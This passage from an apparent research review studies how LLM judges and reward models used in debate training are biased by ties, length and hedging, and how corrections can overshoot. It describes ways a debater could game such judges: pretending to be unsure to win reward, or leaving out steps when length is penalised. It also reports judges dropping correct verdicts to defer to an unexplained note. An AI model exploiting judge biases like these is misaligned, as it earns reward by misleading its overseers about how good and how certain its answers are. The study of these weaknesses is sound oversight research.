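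In the Black Seminoles example, both records would give Coahuila as the answer, but one would list the link to the Mascogos as missing. The judge could then prefer the complete explanation without knowing which answer had citations.

With TRACE, the five judges chose the better explanation in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate comparisons, and the weaker answer never won. The record had to preserve the reasoning. An earlier version kept only what mattered for correctness, so it could remove the citations but also lose the difference in how well the answers were supported.

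A separate tournament gives some evidence that TRACE does not penalize citations. It compared bare answers, full explanations with and without citations, and partial explanations with citations, awarding one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Under plain judging, GPT-5.5 gave full explanations 98.2% of the available points when they had citations and 66.6% when they did not. With TRACE, both versions received about 83%.

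TRACE costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, or roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that its first step may already do some of the judging, since the model has to decide what support is missing in order to fill in the field for it. The high recovery rates don't show how much the second step adds. Like the rates at L0, they also exceed the 91% that full agreement with the annotators would produce, so the model picked a winner in some comparisons that the annotators judged to be ties.

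A simpler approach is to tell the judge what to reward. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) combined step-by-step reasoning with separate scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagreed, the pair counted as a tie. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller and statistically uncertain gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik did not test moderate gaps in explanation like those in TraceJudgeBench, but the result shows debiasing can improve a judge's verdicts overall.

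### What a tie does to a debater's reward

Nobody has trained debaters on verdicts from the TraceJudgeBench prompts, but the arithmetic indicates what those verdicts would reward. Suppose a win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and that a full explanation competes with a partial one for the same correct answer. The full explanation's expected advantage is

P(full explanation wins) − P(partial explanation wins)

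With Claude's rates on the moderate pairs, this advantage is 1.00 at L0, about 0.72 at L3 and 0.11 at L4. With GPT-5.5, it is only 0.02 at L4.

Opposing debaters usually defend different answers, so they would seldom face this exact comparison. It matters more when a training method compares several arguments for the same side. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes an advantage for each:

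advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely. If every response in the group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training (*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, 2026).

A group might contain four full explanations and four partial ones, with the judge comparing each to the same partial explanation. If the partial ones always tied, and each full one won at the judge's measured rate and otherwise tied, fewer than 1% of such groups would consist entirely of ties at Claude's L3 rate. The share would be 63% at Claude's L4 rate and 92% at GPT-5.5's L4 rate. The debater could not learn from these all-tie groups to prefer a full explanation.

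Even when scores differ, they can slow learning if they are too close together. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (2026) found that some common ways of training reward models lead them to give good and bad explanations similar scores. Reward models that kept the scores further apart led to faster training and better explanations.

Debate training can hide differences in explanation even when the judge never calls a tie. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used voted only on Alice's final answer, so two correct solutions that each win all eight votes earn the same reward. A better explanation raises the reward only when it changes a vote.

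Elasky and colleagues argue that wrongly accepting an answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward. By that standard, calling a tie between two correct answers is a fairly mild error. But the tie gives a full explanation no more reward than a partial one, and if training also penalizes length, as Kenton and colleagues did for their critics, leaving out steps earns a higher reward.

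## When the preference reverses: short answers and hedged answers

The strict prompts in TraceJudgeBench mostly turned wins for the better explanation into ties. A stronger correction can make the better explanation lose. A judge that once favoured long or confident answers may come to favour short or hesitant ones, and this reversed preference changes what a debater has to do to win. Several experiments show such a reversal for length. A reversal is harder to produce for hedging, because most uncorrected judges penalize it, often heavily, and a correction would have to more than offset that penalty.

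### Longer solutions to school mathematics problems

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A small language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer, explaining each step in more detail but keeping the same answer. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171 and the verbose correct ones 477.

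A reward model got a problem right if it scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If the extra words did not affect the scores, accuracy would be the same for concise and verbose solutions.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
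| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

*Share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, from Fein and colleagues. Differences are in percentage points.*

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the concise solutions, so its 83.7% on the verbose ones reflects a preference for length, which helps when the longer solution is always correct. The four newer models prefer shorter solutions. AllenAI's model fell almost to chance on the verbose test, even though the correct solutions there came with fuller explanations.

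Some of that fall may be justified, because the small model that wrote the longer versions could have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should penalize. The test also has no verbose incorrect solutions, so it can't show whether these models penalize extra words as much in wrong answers as in right ones.

### Whether data curation caused the reversal

Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' bias to their training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. This is plausible, but the experiment did not include a version of any newer model trained without that curation. DeBERTa also differs from the newer models in age, architecture and ability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the data.

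Among the newer models, the three Skywork models share a training pipeline, yet their penalties for verbosity range from 7.5 to 13.9 points, which suggests that the underlying language model matters. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B both build on Llama 3.1 8B, but the second has more than three times the penalty of the first. Training must account for much of that gap, though the curation is only one part of the training.

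The newer models also don't penalize long answers in general. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B and between 0.296 and 0.465 for the other three, compared with 0.611 for DeBERTa. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value here means that longer responses tended to score higher. Longer responses may be better on that benchmark, so these figures do not prove a bias towards length, but they do rule out a general penalty for it. JudgeBiasBench also found AllenAI's model to be one of the judges more prone to length bias.

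Fein and colleagues also had another small model write 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem, then measured the correlation between length and reward within each problem. For the four newer models, the average correlation was between −0.024 and +0.030. Ordinary differences in length hardly affected the scores, even for AllenAI's model, which had penalized the verbose rewrites most. These models seem to penalize a padded style of explanation more than length itself. In a debate, a long argument that reads naturally might therefore do well where an equally long one that spells out every step would not.

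### Length corrections that overshoot

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence by training the same reward model with and without a correction. They used a dataset of human choices between pairs of answers. One correction, Bal, balances the training data. Another, Odin, gives the reward model two separate outputs, so that one can absorb the effect of length while the other learns quality.

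Bu and colleagues argue that length is sometimes a legitimate reason to prefer an answer. For example, a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old calls for more words than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their method, ALBM, adds a component that sets how much length should count based on the question. They divided the test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups according to the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

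| Reward model | Correlation of reward with length | Overall accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.51 | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Bal | −0.11 | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | −0.07 | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | −0.02 | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

*From Bu and colleagues.*

Bal and Odin both pushed the correlation slightly below zero and lowered accuracy. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, interpret such losses differently. A reward model that ranked answers by length alone would be right on every pair where people had chosen the longer answer. Losing accuracy on those pairs may only show that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut.

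The error rates partly support both readings. The uncorrected model's error rate was 45 points higher on length-neutral pairs than on length-sensitive ones. Bal's was 7 points lower, so most of the change removed the old bias and a small part created a new one. Zhao and colleagues' argument does not explain why ALBM, which also brought the correlation close to zero, was more accurate than the uncorrected model. ALBM's result suggests that Bal and Odin discarded some useful information about length along with the shortcut.

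The effects were larger after reinforcement learning. Training on Bal's rewards made a language model's responses 37% shorter, while training on the uncorrected rewards made them 32% longer. When GPT-4o compared the two models, Bal's won 25% of the time and lost 45%, and on length-sensitive questions it won 20% and lost 56%. Odin's rewards had a similar negative correlation with length, but training on them made responses 4% longer, and the resulting model nearly broke even, with 28% wins and 31% losses. The sign of the correlation alone therefore does not predict how much training will shorten a model's answers.

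A correction can also overshoot because it assumes the wrong relationship between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steeply with length among short responses but levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly. Suppose that padding raises the reward by one point over the first 200 words and by nothing after that. A penalty of one point per 200 words cancels the bias at 200 words, but at 400 words it subtracts one point too many. A developer who tuned the penalty on short answers would see no remaining bias and would not notice that long answers were being penalized too heavily.

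### Removing length bias across questions and within them

A correction can also overshoot when it measures the bias on the wrong comparison. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how much of a response's reward comes from its length by averaging the rewards of responses of similar length, then subtracts that amount. This raised scores on the original RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

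Fein and colleagues applied this method to their five reward models, using 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts. When they pooled all the responses, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. A judge, however, compares answers to the same question. Within single prompts, the calibration changed the correlation from +0.134 to −0.065 for Skywork-Llama-8B, from +0.065 to −0.138 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and from +0.088 to −0.228 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. All three had mildly favoured longer responses and now favoured shorter ones, and the two Qwen models' new preference was stronger than their old one.

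On GSM8K, the same method produced an error in the other direction. AllenAI's model went from +0.030 to +0.146, and when it picked the best of 64 solutions to each problem, its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Across the five models, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

A possible reason is that harder problems produce longer solutions with lower rewards. When solutions to different problems are pooled, length therefore correlates with lower reward, and the calibration compensates by adding reward to long solutions. But all 64 attempts at a problem share its difficulty, so the added reward introduces a bias toward longer solutions among them. Debate has the same structure because both debaters answer the same question. A developer who checks for length bias across a whole set of debates could miss a reversal within each debate.

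### Judges that start on different sides of neutral

Judges that are prompted rather than trained also differ in their preference for longer or shorter answers, even without a warning about length. Soumik gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer expanded the other without adding facts, so the right verdict was a tie. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

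| Judge | Standard prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Analysis, separate scores and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

*Preference for the longer answer, from Soumik. Zero is neutral.*

Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, small enough that chance could explain it. In 25 other pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, and Claude chose the complete version every time, so any preference it had for short answers did not extend to incomplete ones. The other judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

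None of Soumik's prompts told the judge to disregard length, so we can only infer how such an instruction would affect these judges. If it lowered every score by 0.40, it would bring Gemini 2.5 Pro to neutral and leave Llama close to neutral, but it would move Claude to −0.52 and GPT-4o to −0.44. Real instructions would not shift every judge equally, and the judges that start near neutral might move less. Still, a developer who gives all five judges the same anti-verbosity instruction is correcting a fault that two of them barely have.

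Of the two elaborate prompts in the table, the one in the last column brought Claude's verdicts closer to human preferences, but it also moved Claude from slightly preferring shorter answers to slightly preferring longer ones. A prompt can change how a judge treats length without mentioning length, so a length instruction tuned for one prompt may overcorrect or undercorrect with another.

### Hedged answers usually lose

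LLM judges start out penalizing hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "I am confident that" to answers without changing their content. In one part, the judge decides whether an answer is correct by checking it against a reference answer, so the added phrase should make no difference.

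Hedging made a large difference to Llama-3-8B. On answers written by GPT-4, this judge accepted 95.0% of correct answers when they were worded plainly and 47.8% when they were hedged. Hedging also reduced its acceptance of incorrect answers, from 53.2% to 12.8%. In signal detection terms, its threshold c rose from −0.86 to +0.60 and its discrimination d′ fell from 1.56 to 1.08. Expressions of confidence also lowered acceptance of correct answers, to 90.1%.

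Phrasing affected larger judges less. Llama-3-70B's acceptance of correct answers fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges decided by correctness whatever the phrasing. All the judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier, but Fein and colleagues found a similar penalty in recent reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions from four datasets. When only the correct answer had this opening, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

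Feigned hedging hurts a debater's chances with judges like these. Adding doubt helps only if the judge's correction has gone past the point where an answer scores the same with and without the hedge.

### How a judge should rank hedged answers

Neutrality is not quite the right target either, because an honest expression of doubt is useful to a listener. Fein and colleagues propose this ordering for the rewards of a model that is capable of judging the question:

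r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A correct answer (C) should always score at least as high as an incorrect one (I). Adding an expression of uncertainty (U) should never raise a correct answer's score. It should never lower an incorrect answer's score either, because hedging makes the answer less misleading.

In debate, one side usually has to defend a wrong answer, and the last part of this ordering means that side would always score at least as well by hedging, however sure it sounded in private. It still wouldn't outscore the correct side, since even a hedged correct answer ranks at least as high as a hedged incorrect one. The ordering is therefore safe in a debate as long as the judge can tell which answer is correct. If the judge can't, it also can't tell whether a hedged answer belongs to the second term or the third.

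A model's hedging also reveals little about how sure it is. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often its responses contradicted that sentence. They averaged these estimates for each hedging phrase.

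Within a dataset, the average confidence for each phrase was fairly stable, but the averages were close together, so "perhaps" and "it is likely" often went with similar levels of confidence. Across datasets, most models kept roughly the same ranking of phrases, largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A judge may learn something from whether a model hedged, but has little reason to give one hedging phrase much more weight than another.

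### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected their reward models by changing the models' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes while it reads a text. Just before a reward model gives its score, it has summarized the question and answer in a long list of such numbers, which can be treated as a vector h. The method has three steps:

1. Collect h for many answers with the feature in question and many without it, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answers.
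2. Subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents the feature.
3. For each new answer, subtract from h the part that lies along p, and compute the reward from what remains.

The third step is

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

where p · h measures how far h extends along the direction, and α sets the strength of the correction. An α of 1 removes that part entirely.

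An anti-verbosity instruction pushes every judge the same way, whereas removing a model's internal direction for verbosity can reduce a bias for or against long answers. The removal raised AllenAI's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones about the same. For DeBERTa, which had the opposite bias, it cut accuracy on verbose solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%. This brought the score into line with the model's 45.8% on concise solutions and showed that the model had no real ability on the task.

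Removing the hedging direction at full strength cut the average accuracy penalty for hedged answers from 22.6 points to almost nothing. In two models, the penalty reversed slightly. Hedged correct answers beat incorrect ones more often than direct correct answers did, by 3.6 points for DeBERTa and 1.5 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

### Where the corrected models prefer doubt

Averages near zero can hide large preferences on particular questions. Fein and colleagues also compared direct and hedged wordings of the same correct answer. They split the questions by whether the reward model had ranked the answers correctly when none were hedged. The figures below are for MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 academic subjects.

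| Reward model | Judge had ranked correctly: before → after | Judge had ranked incorrectly: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 64.1% → 58.3% | 48.6% → 39.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5% → 62.7% | 95.4% → 41.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8% → 69.6% | 98.7% → 49.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95.8% → 75.1% | 82.3% → 40.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7% → 65.4% | 98.6% → 33.7% |

*Share of MMLU questions on which the direct wording of the correct answer scored above the hedged wording, before and after the correction, from Fein and colleagues.*

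Before the correction, the four newer models nearly always preferred the direct wording, whether or not they could rank the answers correctly. Afterwards, they still usually preferred it on questions they had ranked correctly. On questions they had ranked incorrectly, they preferred the hedged wording more often than not, and this held in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Fein and colleagues regard this as an improvement because the models now score hedged answers higher where the models are wrong, and it does make the scores a better guide to the reward model's own uncertainty. But the answers in this comparison are all correct, and a debater who knew the right answer would often have scored higher by pretending to be unsure. Hedging also has this advantage on questions the judge cannot answer alone, which debate is meant for. Fein and colleagues did not train a model on the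 corrected rewards, so it is unknown whether a debater would learn to exploit this.

The correction also helped on MMLU, where it raised the rate at which Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct incorrect one from 46.3% to 73.0%. None of the reported comparisons pairs a direct correct answer with a hedged incorrect one, as in the lease dispute, so the experiment does not show how often a corrected model would prefer the hedged incorrect answer.

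Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the correction, so a general benchmark would not have revealed the change. But in the 257 cases where the correction changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain, with an average score of 3.29 out of 10 (on a scale starting at 1), compared with 2.40 for the old choice.

Because of this geometry, a correction can be right on average and wrong for many answers. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and a hedge lowers the reward for each of two answers by two points. For the first answer, 1.5 of those points lie along p, so removing p leaves a penalty of half a point. For the second, the part along p lowers the reward by 2.5 points and the hedge's other effects raise it by half a point, so removing p leaves the hedged wording half a point ahead. The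 average penalty is then zero, but the judge is not neutral on either answer.

### How strong a correction should be

In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues varied α. They first recorded whether a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer to each question. They then attached "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and recorded which label the model preferred. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer higher confidence on the questions it gets right, so the label it preferred would correlate positively with its correctness. The correction removed the directions for all three labels.

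| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

*Correlation between the preferred confidence label and correctness at four strengths of correction, from Fein and colleagues.*

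Each row shows how a model's correlation changes as the strength increases from left to right. Skywork-Qwen-8B started with a weak correlation, which more than doubled at full strength, making it the best calibrated model in the experiment, but vanished at 1.5. Skywork-Llama-8B started with the best calibration of the five models and had little to gain. Half strength made no measurable difference to it, and full strength removed nearly two thirds of its original correlation.

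The formula explains some of this pattern. The correction multiplies the part of h along a direction by (1 − α). At α = 0.5, half of that part remains, and at α = 1.0 none does. At α = 1.5, it has half its original size but the opposite sign, so a feature that used to raise the reward now lowers it.

The fall at full strength, before any change of sign, has a different cause. A reward model's response to stated confidence can reflect both a crude preference for certainty and real information about whether the answer is right. Fein and colleagues expected the correction to help models in which the crude preference dominated and to harm the others, and the results for the two larger Skywork models fit that expectation.

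The table's correlation of zero at 1.5 shows that these models' confidence labels no longer tracked correctness. A model would show no correlation if it always chose "low", always chose "high" or picked labels at random, so the result doesn't establish that the models had come to prefer low confidence. A developer would need the labels themselves to know whether a debater should express high or low confidence.

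Developers can find a suitable strength only by testing several on questions with known answers. The best of the four strengths was 1.0 for both Qwen-based models and 0.5 for both Llama-based ones, although the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was within the margin of error. DeBERTa stayed close to zero at every strength because it can barely do the task and so has no calibration to recover.

### A rubric that favours certainty

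Corrections for rhetoric can also push judges towards confident answers. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K2 model on tasks such as creative writing, where answers can't be checked automatically. The model wrote several responses, then acted as critic and compared them in pairs against written rubrics. The resulting ranking served as the reward.

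Two of the rubrics target ways of influencing the critic. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and the other forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it met the request. Both seem reasonable, since such sentences can win a critic's approval without improving the answer. A third rubric rewards clarity, including a single, well-defined answer when the user wants a choice.

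Moonshot's researchers acknowledge that these rules may favour responses that "appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous questions. They explain that the rules against self-assessment also catch disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and that the demand for one clear answer can discourage responses that are cautious or give several views. The two prohibitions do not mention hedging, but in practice a rule against praising one's own answer also discourages expressing doubt about it.

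The critic in this system would penalize the second debater in the lease dispute for writing "probably", and would penalize an honest debater for the same word. A length penalty can also make models more overconfident. Moonshot does not report how often Kimi K2 overstates its certainty. The problem may be limited because the critic can weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgment and keeps learning from tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers suggest that future rubrics treat calibrated uncertainty separately, which developers could do by asking for a probability and scoring it against the outcome.

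## When distrust makes judges reject correct arguments too

The corrections described so far target particular features of an argument, such as its length or hedging. A developer can also encourage general skepticism by telling a judge not to let anyone change its conclusion. But people and models change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, and a judge that resists false claims may also resist true ones. This is harmful when the judge's first view was wrong.

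### A note that contradicts the judge

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks such as reorganizing files, updating databases and fixing software. The judges could check the facts for themselves by reading a full record of the agent's steps, running code and inspecting the result.

Each judge reviewed every task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then reviewed the task three more times with a note in its prompt saying that a domain expert had already examined the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note gave no reasons. A harmful flip is a correct verdict that became wrong after the note, and a helpful flip is a wrong verdict that became correct.

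In one task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements, then ruled that the agent had failed, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67% of harmful flips followed this pattern, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy with the note |
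|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 | 150 | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 | 81 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 | 126 | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 | 120 | 62.8% |

*Effect of a contradicting note on about 980 tasks per judge, from Brown and colleagues.*

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy did not change because its harmful and helpful flips cancelled out. This result may be partly specific to this test, since Sonnet 4.6 had produced the work it was judging in more than 60% of its tasks, and models tend to favour their own output.

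Notes against good work overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than notes in favour of bad work. On the file tasks, the notes overturned 50% of correct passes and 18% of correct fails, and three of the other four datasets showed the same pattern. In a debate where one side attacks the other's solution, as in the training by Kenton and colleagues, a similar tendency would favour the critic.

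### When standing firm pays

Brown and colleagues then added one line to Sonnet 4.6's prompt, warning that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. Harmful flips fell from 18% to 5% of correct verdicts, and helpful flips from 30% to 12% of wrong verdicts.

The second fall is larger, but it applies to fewer verdicts if the judge is usually right. Let a be the share of tasks that the judge gets right without the note. If the note always contradicts the judge, the instruction changes accuracy by

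gain = 0.13a − 0.18(1 − a)

The gain is positive when a is above 0.58. Sonnet 4.6 was right on 74.7% of tasks, so the instruction should raise its accuracy from 68.8% to 74.0%. A judge that was right half the time would lose 2.5 points of accuracy.

The same calculation works for the three other remedies in the experiment. These were a short guide to careful judging drawn from the judge's past runs, a second pass that overturned any failing verdict that did not cite a specific fault, and a checklist that made the judge cite evidence for every requirement.

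| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Break-even accuracy | Change for Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% | 58% | +5.2 |
| Guide from past runs | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% | 63% | +3.2 |
| Second pass on failing verdicts | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% | 33% | +1.2 |
| Evidence checklist | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% | 85% | −1.3 |

*Flip rates from Brown and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, with changes in percentage points.*

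These gains depend on starting rates that are uncertain. The counts in the earlier table imply that the note flipped 11% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts to wrong and 33% of its wrong verdicts to correct, compared with the 18% and 30% used here. If the instruction lowers those rates from 11% and 33% to the same 5% and 12%, the break-even accuracy rises to about 79%, and Sonnet 4.6 loses about one point of accuracy.

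The experiment also used an unusually bad reviewer. Its notes always contradicted the judge, who was right 75% of the time, so the notes were right only 25% of the time. A real reviewer would often agree with the judge, which wouldn't change the verdict, so the important figure would be how often the judge is right when the two disagree.

Suppose the judge is right on 75 of 100 tasks, the reviewer is right on 80, and their errors are independent. Only the judge is right on 15 tasks, and only the reviewer is right on 20, so the judge is right in only 43% of their disagreements. With the same flip rates as before, the instruction would reduce the number of correct verdicts by between one and two per 100 tasks. If the reviewer were right on only 60 tasks, the judge would be right in 67% of disagreements, and the instruction would increase the number of correct verdicts by about one.

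### How many of the lost corrections were luck

A judge can switch from a wrong verdict to a correct one without learning anything. Brown and colleagues had three models compare the judges' reasoning with and without the note and sort these switches by cause. Across the four judges, 33% came from better investigation, 38% from reinterpreting evidence the judge already had, and 29% from deferring to a note that happened to be right.

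One of the better investigations concerned a claim that a film was on a director's published list of favourites. The website blocked the judge both with and without the note. Without the note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With the note, the judge found an archived copy of the page, saw that the film wasn't on the list, and correctly failed the work.

If Sonnet 4.6 had the same mix of causes, about ten of the 30 percentage points of helpful flips came from better investigation. The 12 points that remained after the instruction could include all of those ten or none, because the causes were classified for judges that had not received the instruction. The instruction could therefore have removed anywhere from zero to about ten points of real corrections.

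When a judge defers to a source and turns out to be right, that is luck only if the source is uninformative. The researchers chose each note to oppose the judge, so agreeing with it showed no skill. But if a reviewer is right more often than the judge, deferring to that reviewer is sensible, even when the reviewer gives no reasons.

The flip rates here may not apply to debate, where debaters give reasons that the judge can weigh. A judge told to distrust unexplained verdicts might be just as open to a good argument.

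### Training models to resist persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, studied models that heard arguments for the other answer. To create training data, two small models discussed trivia questions and wrote several alternative replies at each turn, so that every conversation branched like a tree. Each reply y received a score:

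s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s for every reply that directly follows y

The first term is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply scores well if it is correct or leads the conversation towards correct answers. Training taught a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies at the same point in a conversation.

Some of these pairs reward keeping a correct answer under pressure, and others reward giving up a wrong one. The researchers trained some models only to resist, some only to accept, and some on an equal mixture, which they call persuasion-balanced training. In half of the test conversations, the model's side had the correct answer and the other side argued for a wrong one. The other half reversed these positions.

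| Model and training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no added training | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B, accept only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% |
| Mistral-7B, resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B, mixed | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added training | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
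| Llama-3.1-8B, resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no added training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mixed | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

*Accuracy when the other side argues for a wrong answer (second column) or a correct one (third column), from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues.*

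Resist-only training made Mistral-7B 39 points better at keeping correct answers and 43 points worse at accepting corrections, which is close to a pure shift in its threshold for changing an answer. With mixed training, the model gained less resistance but kept nearly all of its openness to correction. Both Llama models improved on both measures with mixed training, so they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

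The largest model kept fewer correct answers after resist-only training than before it. Its results varied widely between training runs, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found in another test that the model had learned in some runs to refuse to answer. Its low scores here may therefore reflect some refusals as well as stubbornness.

This damage doesn't show up in tests that contain only bad persuasion. In one such test, an adversary argued for false answers over several rounds. The untrained 70B model adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time, the mixed model 22.7% and the resist-only model 15.1%. In another test, the researchers replied to each answer by expressing doubt and asking whether the model was sure. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the mixed model's stayed at about 73%. The resist-only model lost 0.4 points, but only because it started at 43.9%.

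Mixed training may also have taught models to pay little attention to tone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted with about 96% accuracy whether the mixed version of Llama-3.1-8B would change its answer, using only the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each speaker sounded had no significant effect.

A debate judge would benefit from that indifference to tone, but the model's own sense of plausibility is less reliable on questions it knows little about, which are the questions debate is meant for. The method also needs training questions with known answers, though it did transfer beyond trivia to questions that require commonsense reasoning. On those, an untrained 70B model paired with an 8B model reached 78.5% accuracy when the smaller model spoke first and 73.2% when the larger one did. After mixed training of the larger model, the pair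 reached 77.7% and 78.5%, respectively.

### Jurors warned about eyewitnesses

Human judges, too, can only benefit from a debate if they are willing to change their minds. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate made participants more accurate because more of them moved towards the truth than away from it. In a comparison condition, where a single model argued for one answer that could be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so participants would have been no less accurate if they had resisted every argument.

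Courts have long warned people about persuasive but unreliable testimony. In 2012, New Jersey introduced a detailed jury instruction on eyewitness testimony. It explains how memory fails, lists features of a reliable police lineup, and cautions that a witness's confidence alone may not show that an identification is reliable.

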